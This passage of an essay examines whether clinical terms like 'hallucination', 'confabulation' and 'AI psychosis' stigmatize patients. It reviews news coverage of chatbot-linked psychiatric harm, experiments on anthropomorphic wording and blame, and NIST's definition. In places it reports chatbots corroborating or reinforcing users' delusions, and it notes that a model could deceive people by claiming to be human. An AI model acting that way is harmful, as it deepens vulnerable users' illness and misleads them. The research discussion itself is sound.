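The experiment closest to testing casual metaphor is about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *Give up the #OCD jokes on Twitter, they won't make you popular* (Jarrett, 2015) describes how Rachel Pavelko and Jessica Myrick invented several Twitter accounts and showed nearly 600 people one account each. Every account had 15 recent tweets, nine of them unrelated to OCD. Depending on the account, the other six treated the disorder respectfully, trivialized it ("#ThatsSoOCD"), or did both.

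People who saw the trivializing tweets were no more likely to want to keep their distance from people with OCD. They did think less of the person tweeting if that person didn't have OCD. This is evidence against a large, immediate effect of casual language. But the public doesn't fear OCD the way it fears psychosis, and reading one account is very different from hearing a metaphor for years.

Another experiment did find an effect of wording. Darcy Haag Granello of Ohio State University and a colleague gave 251 counselors and trainees a questionnaire about their attitudes, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Half received a version using "schizophrenic" and half a version using "person with schizophrenia". According to Medical Xpress (2021), those who read "schizophrenic" gave more authoritarian, more socially restrictive and less benevolent answers.

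This result is worrying because counselors treat patients and should know better than most people how to regard them. But it concerns what to call a person, and every question the counselors answered was about people with schizophrenia. A sentence about a chatbot's false citation isn't about patients. The wording was also part of the questionnaire, so the study shows that it changed the answers given at the time, not that it had a lasting effect.

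Other research on labels is mixed. In *Does labeling matter?*, different general terms for mental disorder produced no clear differences in attitudes or in how much distance people wanted to keep, although people tended to see the more specific label "depression" more negatively. Dings's review of the field, *Beyond Case Vignettes*, cites a large 2021 study in which the choice of term had unexpectedly small effects on attitudes. It also cites a 22-study review that advised against general claims about labels because results differed so much between diagnoses.

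A simple answer is unlikely, because Dings's own experiment found that a clinical label can make people seem both more alien and less to blame. At Saarland University in Germany, 88 psychology students rated short descriptions of behavior, such as being uncomfortable with changes to a routine. Half of the students also saw a diagnosis after each description. Those students thought the behavior was rarer, less like their own and more typical of someone who needs help. But they thought the person was less to blame, and they didn't find the behavior any less acceptable. The effects were strongest for schizophrenia and autism.

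No study seems to have tested whether calling AI errors "hallucinations" changes attitudes to people who hallucinate. It wouldn't be hard to design one. Researchers could give people an article about chatbot errors that says "hallucinated" in some copies and "made up" in others. Later, in what looked like a separate survey, they could ask the same people how much they would trust a colleague who sometimes hears voices. One article would probably have little or no effect, so the researchers would need a large sample and ideally repeated exposure over several weeks.

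Until someone does this, the claim that the AI usage increases stigma is a plausible guess. Indirect evidence suggests any effect of a single use is small, since researchers have struggled to find consistent effects even for words applied directly to patients. But people now hear about AI hallucinations often, so small effects could add up.

A writer who can just as easily say "made up" doesn't need proof that "hallucinate" does harm, because courtesy to readers who have hallucinations is reason enough to avoid the word. An organization that wants to ban it, or a critic who accuses others of harming patients by using it, needs better evidence than anyone has produced so far.

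### Confabulation, amnesia and lobotomy

If the stigma argument applies to "hallucination", it should also apply to "confabulation", which is the name of a symptom. Sui and colleagues report the view that "confabulation" is more neutral and more sensitive to people with mental health disorders. Von Csefalvay thinks it is "just as bad", because it means something like lying in everyday use and refers to a cognitive dysfunction in technical use.

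"Confabulation" may be more harmful than "hallucination" in one respect. Confabulating involves saying false things, which hallucinating need not, so comparing a chatbot to a patient who confabulates links the patient with false statements much more directly. The best defence of "confabulation" is that most people have never heard of it, so they have few prejudices about it for the metaphor to reinforce. That advantage would shrink if the word became popular. Hatem and colleagues didn't mention patients who confabulate when they dropped the word.

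People also borrow other clinical words for machines, and the argument doesn't apply equally to all of them. Nielsen and Osler note that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion, and say that the company has "lobotomised" it. Doctors performed lobotomies on real psychiatric patients, often with terrible results, so the comparison may well offend. But the users who make it sympathise with the companion as the patient and blame the company. The comparison seems unlikely to make anyone think less of people with mental illness, though it does encourage the idea that the companion was a person.

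Saying that a chatbot has "amnesia" when it loses track of earlier conversations links a real symptom with a defect, so the first two premises hold. Whether this adds to stigma is again unknown, but people with memory loss probably face less fear and suspicion than people with psychosis. "Brain rot" is slang rather than a diagnosis. It refers to what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people, and some AI researchers have borrowed it for models that get worse after training on such content. The phrase might upset someone whose relative has dementia, but it doesn't name a symptom of dementia.

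### When the label is for a person

"AI psychosis" raises the question of harm more directly than "AI hallucination" does, because it labels the user. "AI hallucination" can affect a patient only if a reader connects the chatbot with the patient. Dings describes a 1987 theory, the modified labeling approach, which holds that a label doesn't cause an illness but does shape how people with the illness see themselves.

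Nielsen and Osler worry that the label will discourage people from getting help. Someone with an intense attachment to a chatbot may hide it from family, friends and doctors for fear of being called psychotic or delusional. Those are the people best placed to notice if the attachment turns into something worse. Secrecy would also leave the user with only the chatbot to talk to about it. At Vanderbilt, most of the patients whose symptoms raters linked to chatbots were in their first episode of psychosis, which is when a worried relative might help most.

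The label could also have the opposite effect. A person who has read about "AI psychosis" may recognize it in themselves or a relative sooner than they would recognize "delusional disorder". The name may also be easier to accept than "schizophrenia", because it suggests that a product harmed the user. In Dings's experiment, people who saw a diagnosis blamed the person less. A user who feels less ashamed might be more willing to see a doctor.

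But the same feature could delay treatment. A family that blames the chatbot might delete the app and wait for the trouble to pass, even if the illness would continue without the chatbot. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. Researchers could ask newly ill patients and their families when they first heard the term and whether it made them seek help earlier or later.

The label may also add stigma to the word "psychosis" itself. *Stigmatisation of schizophrenia, psychosis and autism in flemish newspapers* (Thys and Struyven, 2021) graded 5,337 articles from seven Belgian newspapers for stigmatizing content. Coverage of schizophrenia was mostly negative from 2008 to 2017, while coverage of psychosis, examined only from 2013, was mostly positive. The study included "psychosis" because some people had proposed it as the basis for a less stigmatizing name for schizophrenia. It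 covers one region and predates today's chatbots. Since 2025, many newspaper readers have met the word in stories about a man who killed his mother or a user who thought a program was a god. If those stories have made "psychosis" as frightening as "schizophrenia", patients have lost a less stigmatizing word for their illness.

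## How news reports describe these failures

Most people presumably know "AI psychosis" from the news, since few have met anyone who has had it. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found that news coverage of harm to chatbot users was mostly about deaths. The coverage usually attributed the harm to the chatbot's behavior but almost never relied on medical records.

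### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

Chung and colleagues searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" together with "suicide", "delusion", "psychosis" and similar words. They used a private browser window so that earlier searches wouldn't affect the results, and checked the first 100 results for each query. Articles qualified if they were in English or French and described a specific person whose mental health got worse around the time they used a chatbot. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, and they covered 36 cases.

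Two people then coded each article using definitions written in advance. For example, they called a headline "alarmist" if it emphasized danger, catastrophe or an imminent threat. The totals below vary because some entries were missing.

| What they coded | Most common result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Suicide, 35 of 61 | Psychiatric hospitalization, 12; other outcomes, 14 |
| Main cause | The AI system's behavior, 45 of 61 | Company or design choices, 8; mixed or unclear, 6; failure of regulation or the platform, 2 |
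| Causal wording | "Alleged", 33 of 61 | "Contributed to", 14; "caused", 5; other or unclear, 9 |
| Main evidence | Chat logs or screenshots, 34 of 61 | Family testimony, 8; lawsuits, 7; police or medical documents, 1; multiple, other or unknown, 11 |
| Headline tone | Alarmist, 29 of 71 | Neutral, 16; concern or warning, 10; moral panic, 8; informational, 8 |
| Calls for regulation | Present, 51 of 60 | Absent, 9 |

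Fatal outcomes were even more common in the articles about minors (19 of 21) than in those about adults (17 of 35).

Only five articles said outright that a chatbot "caused" the harm. Reporters' wording was mostly more careful than Chung and colleagues had expected, since they had thought many would make stronger causal claims than their evidence supported. Of the five articles, only one relied mainly on chat logs, while two relied on family testimony and two on other or unknown evidence.

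"Alleged" is only a limited safeguard, though, because readers learn from it that the claim is unproven but not what else might explain the harm. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and 38 gave no clear information about whether the person had a history of mental illness. An article could be accurate and still leave out that the user had also stopped taking medication or hardly slept for a week.

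Relying on chat logs has a similar drawback, because a log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of the user's health. The family or lawyers who supply the log may also choose which parts a reporter sees.

These figures are also relevant to the worry that some descriptions of AI failures let developers escape blame. Reporters named the system's behavior as the main cause more than five times as often as the company's choices. But most of the articles also included calls for regulation, and at least 42 of the 71 mentioned a lawsuit, so readers were likely to learn that the company might be responsible even when the reporter attributed the harm to the chatbot.

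### What the counts cannot show

The percentages are shares of articles, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of cases. A suicide covered by ten outlets was counted ten times, so the study doesn't show that more than half of the 36 cases ended in suicide.

News articles also can't show how common such harm is. Chung and colleagues conclude that severe outcomes "appear rare". They may be right, but they acknowledge that they have no figure for the total number of chatbot users.

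Chung and colleagues also treat the similarity of the stories as a sign of a credible risk. This would be stronger evidence if the stories were independent, but many were about the same people. They themselves suggest that lawsuits give journalists a structured story, identifiable people and documents to quote. That could make even unrelated cases sound alike.

The sample also covers only a short period. The search included articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 came out between September 16, 2025 and January 19, 2026, possibly because Google News ranked newer articles higher. The sample therefore leaves out the *Rolling Stone* and *New York Times* stories from May and June 2025. The results are best read as describing four months in which lawsuits attracted a lot of coverage.

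The study's search terms included "AI psychosis", but the researchers didn't report how many articles used it. They also had no outcome category for psychosis, so they would presumably have recorded a psychotic episode under hospitalization or "other harm".

### Do reporters give the machine a mind?

A much larger study looked at how reporters describe the technology itself. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America, published between 2022 and 2024. They wanted to know how often journalists used *mentalistic* descriptions, which attribute human-like thinking to a language model. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

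1. They found 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, or about 9% of the total.
2. Of these, 742 (45%) described a model as *agentic*, meaning as something that acts.
3. Of those, 144 described it in mentalistic terms. That is 9% of the articles about language models.

The study also gives this last figure as 0.8% of all 18,032 articles, but that understates how common the practice is, since most of those articles weren't about language models. Even at 9%, mentalistic descriptions were far from dominant. Their use varied between outlets, with *The New York Times*, *The Straits Times* and the news agency AFP using them more than expected, but not significantly between regions.

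Counting such descriptions doesn't show what the writers meant by them. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some writers were uncritically repeating companies' claims, while others were using routine shorthand or even attacking the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Reporters rarely denied outright that a model has agency, doing so in only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject.

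Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University reached a similar conclusion from a different collection of news. They searched more than 20 billion words from 20 countries for verbs such as "thinks", "knows" and "understands" used with terms like "AI" and "ChatGPT", according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. They were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reports. Even a verb like "learns" did not always imply that the program was like a person when they read it in context.

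Both studies weaken the claim that newspapers constantly portray chatbots as people. But those three verbs describe apparent abilities, and neither study shows how often reporters use clinical words for failures.

Nguyen and Wischnewski's study comes closest to showing how news reports use "hallucination". They used a program that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. It placed "Bard" and "Gemini", the names of Google's chatbot, near "hallucination", and "ChatGPT" near words about education. This doesn't measure how often articles used "hallucination" about each chatbot, or show that Google's made more errors. Only about 16% of the articles on language models mentioned Bard or Gemini, compared with 82.5% for ChatGPT, so a few widely reported mistakes could have had a large effect on the result.

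The researchers also found no descriptions of models as having feelings or experiences. A patient's hallucination is an experience, so they apparently didn't count "hallucination" as attributing one to the machine. That is reasonable if reporters use it as a technical term, but the low figures then can't show whether the word suggests a mind to readers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often newspapers use "hallucination" for AI errors. A useful study would collect reports of the same incidents, such as lawyers filing invented citations, and compare how often reporters wrote "hallucinated", "made up" or simply "false". It could also check whether reporters who wrote "hallucinated" explained the word.

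### From newspapers to journals and back

Psychiatrists took some of their first evidence about AI-associated delusions from the press. In 2025 Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues posted a paper that examined 17 cases from media reports, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. A later version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covered 20 such cases, as Augustin and colleagues note. A conference abstract, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), puts the number at about 15 and lists both news stories and published case reports among its sources.

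Morrin and colleagues found three recurring themes:

- The user has a spiritual revelation or a messianic mission.
- The user believes that the AI is sentient or a god.
- The user has a romantic delusion about the AI or is otherwise attached to it.

Many of these users began with practical tasks and gradually became fixated on the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues conclude that current evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing schizophrenia in people who didn't have it.

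The themes describe the cases that reporters chose to cover. An editor is probably more interested in someone who thinks a chatbot is a god than in someone whose chatbot agreed that the neighbors were stealing the mail. The second kind of delusion could therefore be more common among patients and still be missing from the list.

Journalists then reported Morrin's paper as research. In *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder*, an article on the technology site Futurism, Landymore quotes Derrick Hull, a clinical psychologist who is helping to build a therapy chatbot, as preferring "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis". Landymore adds that this "echoes" the King's College study. But Morrin and colleagues cite "Dupré 2025", apparently Maggie Harrison Dupré, who also writes for Futurism. The site's readers may therefore have met some of the same cases twice, first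 as news and later as scientific findings. In June 2026 Dupré covered another paper on delusional spirals, in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026).

Claims can also become stronger as they are reported. According to Landymore's headline, a psychologist says that AI "is causing" new types of disorder, but in the article Hull only predicts new categories "in the years ahead". Hull's main example is a man who thought he had founded a new field of mathematics with ChatGPT's help. He lost his certainty as soon as he got a response from Google's Gemini describing the work as a convincing but false narrative. A belief that someone gives up that easily is closer to an ordinary mistake than to a delusion.

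Landymore also writes that many of the reported cases involve people with no history of mental illness. In Chung and colleagues' sample, only eight of the 71 articles explicitly said that the person had no such history, while 12 reported one. The sample may not match the cases Landymore had in mind, but it suggests that "no history" could sometimes mean that nobody mentioned one.

Later publications by doctors refer to this literature. Caldwell and Ho cite Morrin's paper in their December 2025 case report. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes its patient, who had delusions and disturbed sleep but no hallucinations, as consistent with "media-reported accounts". As late as June 2026, Tong and colleagues built a review from media accounts, court documents and a published collection of cases, and the same person could easily appear in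 all three.

A doctor can reasonably cite a paper based on news stories, and a case report still adds new evidence if the doctor examined the patient. But a news story, a review that includes it and an article about the review are not three independent confirmations.

Reporters also find stories through one another. Rebecca Ruiz of Mashable told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the idea for an explainer on AI psychosis came from a *New York Times* report and from Keith Sakata's post about a dozen patients. The *Times* story also led Ruiz to Etienne Brisson, founder of a support group called the Human Line Project. The group later supplied many of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed, so even some research based on original conversations drew on a group that the press had helped publicize.

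### What the press got right

Reporters can fairly say that they drew attention to real harm before clinical data existed. The first widely read stories appeared about six months before doctors published a clinical case, and counts from hospital records came later still. Landymore argues that the label "AI psychosis" took hold only because there was so little scientific literature, and that a slightly wrong name matters less than warning people and holding companies to account.

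The timing of news coverage supports this defence. Doctors often learn of a drug's rare side effects from scattered reports before anyone runs a study, and Chung and colleagues think news coverage can do the same for chatbots. Reporters also published material that psychiatrists could examine. Augustin and colleagues discuss a press report about a man who panicked because he couldn't reach "Xia", his imagined romantic partner on Gemini. The chatbot replaced its usual long replies with short, reassuring sentences. Augustin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it was adapting to his language.

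Morrin and a colleague had noticed patients like this before they reviewed the media cases, according to a *Guardian* article quoted by Slashdot, so the idea didn't come only from the press. Some reporters tried to correct misunderstandings. Ruiz thought that "AI psychosis" could be "a very sensational term", and wanted readers to know that long conversations wouldn't suddenly give them schizophrenia.

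The press deserves credit for finding the problem, but its cases aren't necessarily a good guide to how often the problem occurs or what a typical patient is like. Researchers who use news stories could reduce confusion by giving each person a single identifier, as Chung and colleagues did, and by stating whether a clinician had examined that person. They could then test whether Morrin's three themes also appear among patients whom no reporter has written about.

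## Does the wording change what readers believe?

Most objections to words like "hallucination" assume that readers would think differently about AI if writers used other words. Freire and colleagues say that how we describe AI systems influences how people understand them and what roles they are allowed to play in society. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the same concern about policy documents. Smith and colleagues think a more precise metaphor could improve public understanding.

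These are all predictions about readers, so experiments can test them. Existing experiments have studied human-like language in general rather than clinical words, and most found that changing the wording alone made little or no difference.

### Blame for bad advice

The experiment most relevant to the worry about blame is Petersen and Almor's (2025) *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. One version described the chatbot as acting for itself. It "tried to provide" good advice, used "what it knew" about patients, and "made an error". The other version described it as a tool that a company had designed, and the bad recommendation "was generated by"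 it. The students then rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100, and rated their own experience with AI.

Petersen and Almor describe an earlier experiment that gave good reason to expect an effect. Readers blamed a Mrs. Smith more for a fire, and held her liable for more of the cost, when the text said that she "toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled". Another group later replicated this result.

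Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and kept 122, mostly dropping those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. They report that students with little AI experience held the chatbot more responsible when it was the agent (p = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience), while more experienced students did not. They also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility, which is what critics of human-like language fear. But the average ratings barely differ:

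| Who was responsible | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as tool | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 49.9 | 49.1 | 0.02 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 | 0.12 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 | 0.03 |

The company's average rating is slightly higher in the agent version, the opposite of the reported effect. Petersen and Almor say the averages are not very informative because the ratings were so unevenly spread. That is fair, since the most common ratings for the chatbot were 0, 50 and 100, which suggests students disagreed about whether a program can be responsible at all. But when a statistical model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its "main effect" usually describes people at one level of experience, not the average reader. The result for the company is therefore weak evidence that human-like wording protects companies in general.

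The two versions differ in wording as well as grammar, because only the agent version calls the bad advice an error. Readers may forgive an error more easily than a dangerous recommendation without that label.

### Trust and perceived minds

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording affects trust among 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. The researchers invented 16 products and wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each, one human-like and one plain. For example, they described an assistant called Cameron as powered by "artificial intelligence" in the human-like pitch and by "automatic pattern matching" in the plain one. Participants saw eight pairs of similar products, with one pitch of each kind in every pair. Depending on the study, they chose the product they would trust more themselves, the one they thought would give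 its users better output, or both.

Participants chose the human-like pitch 51.0% of the time when asked which product they would trust more, and 50.9% of the time when asked which would produce better output. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Some products did better with human-like pitches and others with plain ones, but with so many comparisons, a few differences would probably look significant by chance. In a second round, the researchers used a different kind of human-like language for each product, and only the preference for personal assistants described in human-like terms clearly reappeared.

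Participants had to choose between two products, which limits what this result shows. Some distrusted both and picked the one that could do less damage, so the wording could have raised or lowered trust in both without affecting the choice. Plain wording also misled a few people. One thought a legal product was probably more accurate because "this one doesn't use neural networks", and another wrote "I prefer this to AI" about a product that was AI. Anyone who proposes a replacement for "hallucination" should also check how readers understand the replacement.

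A stronger intervention did change beliefs. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7:

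| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Although the companion group saw more of a mind in the models, its trust in their output averaged 4.31, below the tool group's 4.77.

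Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect on perceived minds. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and every video group was within about a percentage point of that figure.

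The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. That video explained that a model writes by predicting the next word, which may have made viewers more alert to nonsense. This explanation, rather than the lack of human-like words, seems to have helped.

### Seven pages of human-like prose

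Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the wording experiment with the longest texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They collected 900 responses from people in the United States with no background in computer science, and kept the 815 that passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totaling seven or eight pages.

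Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. One group read, in human-like language, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them" instead. A fifth group read about catastrophic risks from AI, so the researchers could check whether one sitting can change opinions at all.

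Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for or against the absence of an effect. A factor of 5 in favor of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers thought worth detecting. They counted factors above 3 as moderate evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2, and was inconclusive for the other. The evidence for language models alone was weaker. It favored no effect for seven outcomes and was inconclusive for six.

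Readers' ratings of AI's impact on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale after they read articles on language models, whether the version they read used more human-like verbs or fewer. The articles on catastrophic risks lowered the same rating by 0.40 points, and confidence in safety testing by 0.32. So alarming claims changed readers' views, but using more human-like verbs in a neutral article did not.

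The result for blame is less convincing. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording of the articles made no clear difference to these rankings, but neither did the articles on catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues showed that opinions of AI can shift in one sitting, but they did not show that this measure of blame can. A ranking of three parties may be too crude to register a small change.

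The human-like articles on language models also never use the word "hallucination", although Hou and colleagues give it in their introduction as an example of language critics object to.

### Why the results differ

In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2023, *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*) found that people reacted more favorably to a system's error if the researchers had described the system as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". They suggest that people expect a rule-based algorithm to repeat its mistake but think a self-learning system may improve.

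If they are right, "hallucination" might have a similar effect. A reader who takes it to mean a passing episode should expect the error not to recur, and so forgive it sooner than an error called a "defect". But "AI" and "algorithmic" also gave participants information about whether the system could learn, and "hallucination" does not.

Favorable wording may also fail to preserve trust when the damage is serious. The University at Buffalo (2025) reports a survey experiment with more than 300 working adults, who forgave small mistakes more readily if the AI had a reputation for competence. After a major error, their trust fell sharply regardless of the AI's reputation.

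| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | The wording of a report of one failure | Responsibility for that failure | A possible effect on readers with little AI experience |
| Inie and colleagues | The wording of short product pitches | Which of two products to trust | No overall preference |
| Chen and colleagues | The message of a short video | The models' mental capacities, and whether to accept their answers | More perceived mind after the companion video; reliance mostly unchanged |
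| Hou and colleagues | The wording of seven or eight pages | Opinions of AI, and blame in unrelated cases | No substantial effect |
| Candrian and Scherer | The name and description of the system | Trust and satisfaction after an error | A milder reaction to "AI" |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate wording from content. The companion video suggested that language models might genuinely connect with people, and the articles on catastrophic risks made frightening claims about the future, whereas Inie et al. and Hou et al. tried to change only the words and keep the claims the same. Words that convey information can matter a good deal. In the experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions and were less inclined to agree with a search engine's answers when those answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but…".

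The experiments also differed in what participants judged. Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles and then judged unrelated mishaps, whereas Petersen and Almor's judged the same failure they had just read about. Reading a news report that a chatbot "hallucinated" a court case is more like what Petersen and Almor's participants did, so Hou and colleagues' larger study doesn't settle the question that the smaller one raised.

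Sample size also limits the effects these studies could detect. With about 60 people in each group, Petersen and Almor's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a simple difference of about half a standard deviation. Hou and colleagues had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations for language models alone, or 0.2 for both technologies together. All of these studies could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

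Each experiment exposed people to the wording once, while newspaper readers have seen "hallucination" for years. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up with repetition. Years of reading might also have shaped opinions so thoroughly that one more article adds nothing, in which case a single-session experiment would miss the word's influence.

### A warning from crime metaphors

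Psychologists have long disputed whether one metaphorical word can change people's opinions. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short text describing crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to want enforcement, such as more police patrols and harsher sentences, while readers of the "virus" version were more likely to want social reform. This happened even when the versions differed by a single word. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that people who couldn't remember the metaphor were affected just as much as those who could.

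*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) then reported four experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people's understanding of one of the answer options had changed since 2011. When they took current attitudes into account, they found an effect of the metaphor in the same data where Steen and colleagues had found none.

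This dispute is a good reason to distrust a small effect that depends on how researchers sort the answers, though it doesn't show that metaphors have no influence. Researchers should decide on the main outcome and the analysis before they collect data. They should also expect results to go out of date, because "hallucination" may have made readers think of a patient in 2022 and may now make them think of a chatbot first.

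### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have directly compared the terms "hallucination", "confabulation", "fabrication" and "error". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier studies of how people respond to AI errors, but those studies vary things like warnings and explanations, not what the error is called.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could start as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did. In *Metaphors We Think With*, they asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus, to learn what each metaphor might suggest about crime. Here they could ask what should happen when a person hallucinates, when someone fabricates a document, and so on. The main experiment could then have these parts:

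1. **Text.** Everyone reads a short report about a lawyer whose brief cites a judgment that no court issued. One sentence varies: "The judgment was a hallucination", "a confabulation", "a fabrication" or "an error". The grammar stays the same, so the researchers can't mistake its effect for that of the word. Other participants read about a medical or financial mistake, in case the result depends on the story.
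2. **A check on the measure.** A fifth group reads the "error" version with an added sentence saying that the company knew about the problem and released the chatbot anyway. If this doesn't increase blame for the company, the measure is too insensitive for the other results to mean much.
3. **Main outcome.** Participants rate the company's responsibility from 0 to 100.
4. **Other outcomes.** They rate the lawyer and the chatbot in the same way, and say whether the chatbot would probably make the same mistake tomorrow and what would prevent it. They then answer factual questions with a chatbot's help, while the researchers count how often they check its answers.
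5. **Understanding.** At the end, participants say what they took the word to mean. This matters most for "confabulation", since many of them will never have seen it before.

The sample has to be large because any effect is probably small. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. In Petersen and Almor's data, that would be about 4.6 points out of 100 on the company's rating. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

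n = 2 × (a + b)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect, a depends on how strict the test is, and b on how likely the experiment should be to detect the effect. Comparing each of the other three words with "error" means three tests, so the usual 5% threshold should be divided by three, which makes a about 2.39. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, b is about 1.28. Then

n = 2 × (2.39 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 675

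A study with five groups would need about 3,400 people, roughly four times as many as Hou and colleagues had. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 13,500 people.

If readers blamed the company less for a "hallucination" than for an "error", that would support the argument that the word leads people to blame developers too little. If the word only made readers think the mistake was less likely to happen again, a better criticism would be that it makes errors look like passing episodes. If the added sentence clearly increased blame and none of the words did, critics would have to argue that the words affect readers through repetition.

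The effect of seeing a word repeatedly is harder to test. Researchers could send volunteers a weekly news digest for several months, with "hallucination" in some copies and "false output" in others, and then ask the volunteers whom they blame for the errors. But both groups would also come across "hallucination" elsewhere, so even a careful study would probably underestimate the word's long-term influence.

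## What happens when regulators and courts use the words

Words can affect what the law requires of a chatbot's developer as well as what people think of the chatbot. Maas's *AI is Like…*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes five ways metaphors influence policy, from what engineers invent to how judges apply statutes. One of its examples concerns false output and Section 230 of a 1996 US law, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, its developer may get some of this protection, but if they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the developer may be liable for what it writes.

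A court can use the label "search engine" to decide which rules apply to a product, while "hallucination" describes something that goes wrong with it. Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, and none is a clinical word for an error, though the review mentions in passing that language models tend to "hallucinate" facts. So even if metaphors often influence the law, clinical ones may not. A simple test is to replace the clinical word in an official text with "false output" and see whether anyone's duties change.

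### NIST's "confabulation"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a supplement on generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, which lists 12 risks. The second is "confabulation", meaning "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST's longer description also covers:

- output that diverges from the prompt or other input
- output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context
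- made-up reasoning or citations that seem to support an answer.

It adds that a model could "similarly" deceive people by falsely claiming to be human.

NIST's definition thus covers both main senses of "hallucination", output that is unfaithful to a source and output that is false. If a summary corrected the date of the first Ebola outbreak without saying so, it would count as confabulation because it diverges from its source article, even though the corrected date is true. The definition also covers both a chatbot that gives the same wrong dose every time and one that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude the consistent error from confabulation, and Kim and colleagues exclude the alternating one. A hospital that wrote "no confabulation, as NIST defines it" into a contract would therefore be asking for more than either research test can check.

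In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to AI. NIST considers this a risk in its own right, but it doesn't mention that "confabulation" is open to the same objection because it also implies a speaker with beliefs.

The definition is better, since it refers mostly to "content" and "outputs". NIST also calls confabulations a natural result of how the models work. It borrowed the name of a symptom but didn't describe the errors as episodes of illness.

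The NIST document is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty, but other organizations can give its terms practical force. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has drafted AI requirements that use "confabulation" and cite NIST, though it uses the word differently. HITRUST says it chose the word because confabulation is almost always unwanted, whereas hallucination is often a useful feature of AI systems. NIST gives "hallucinations" as an informal name for confabulation.

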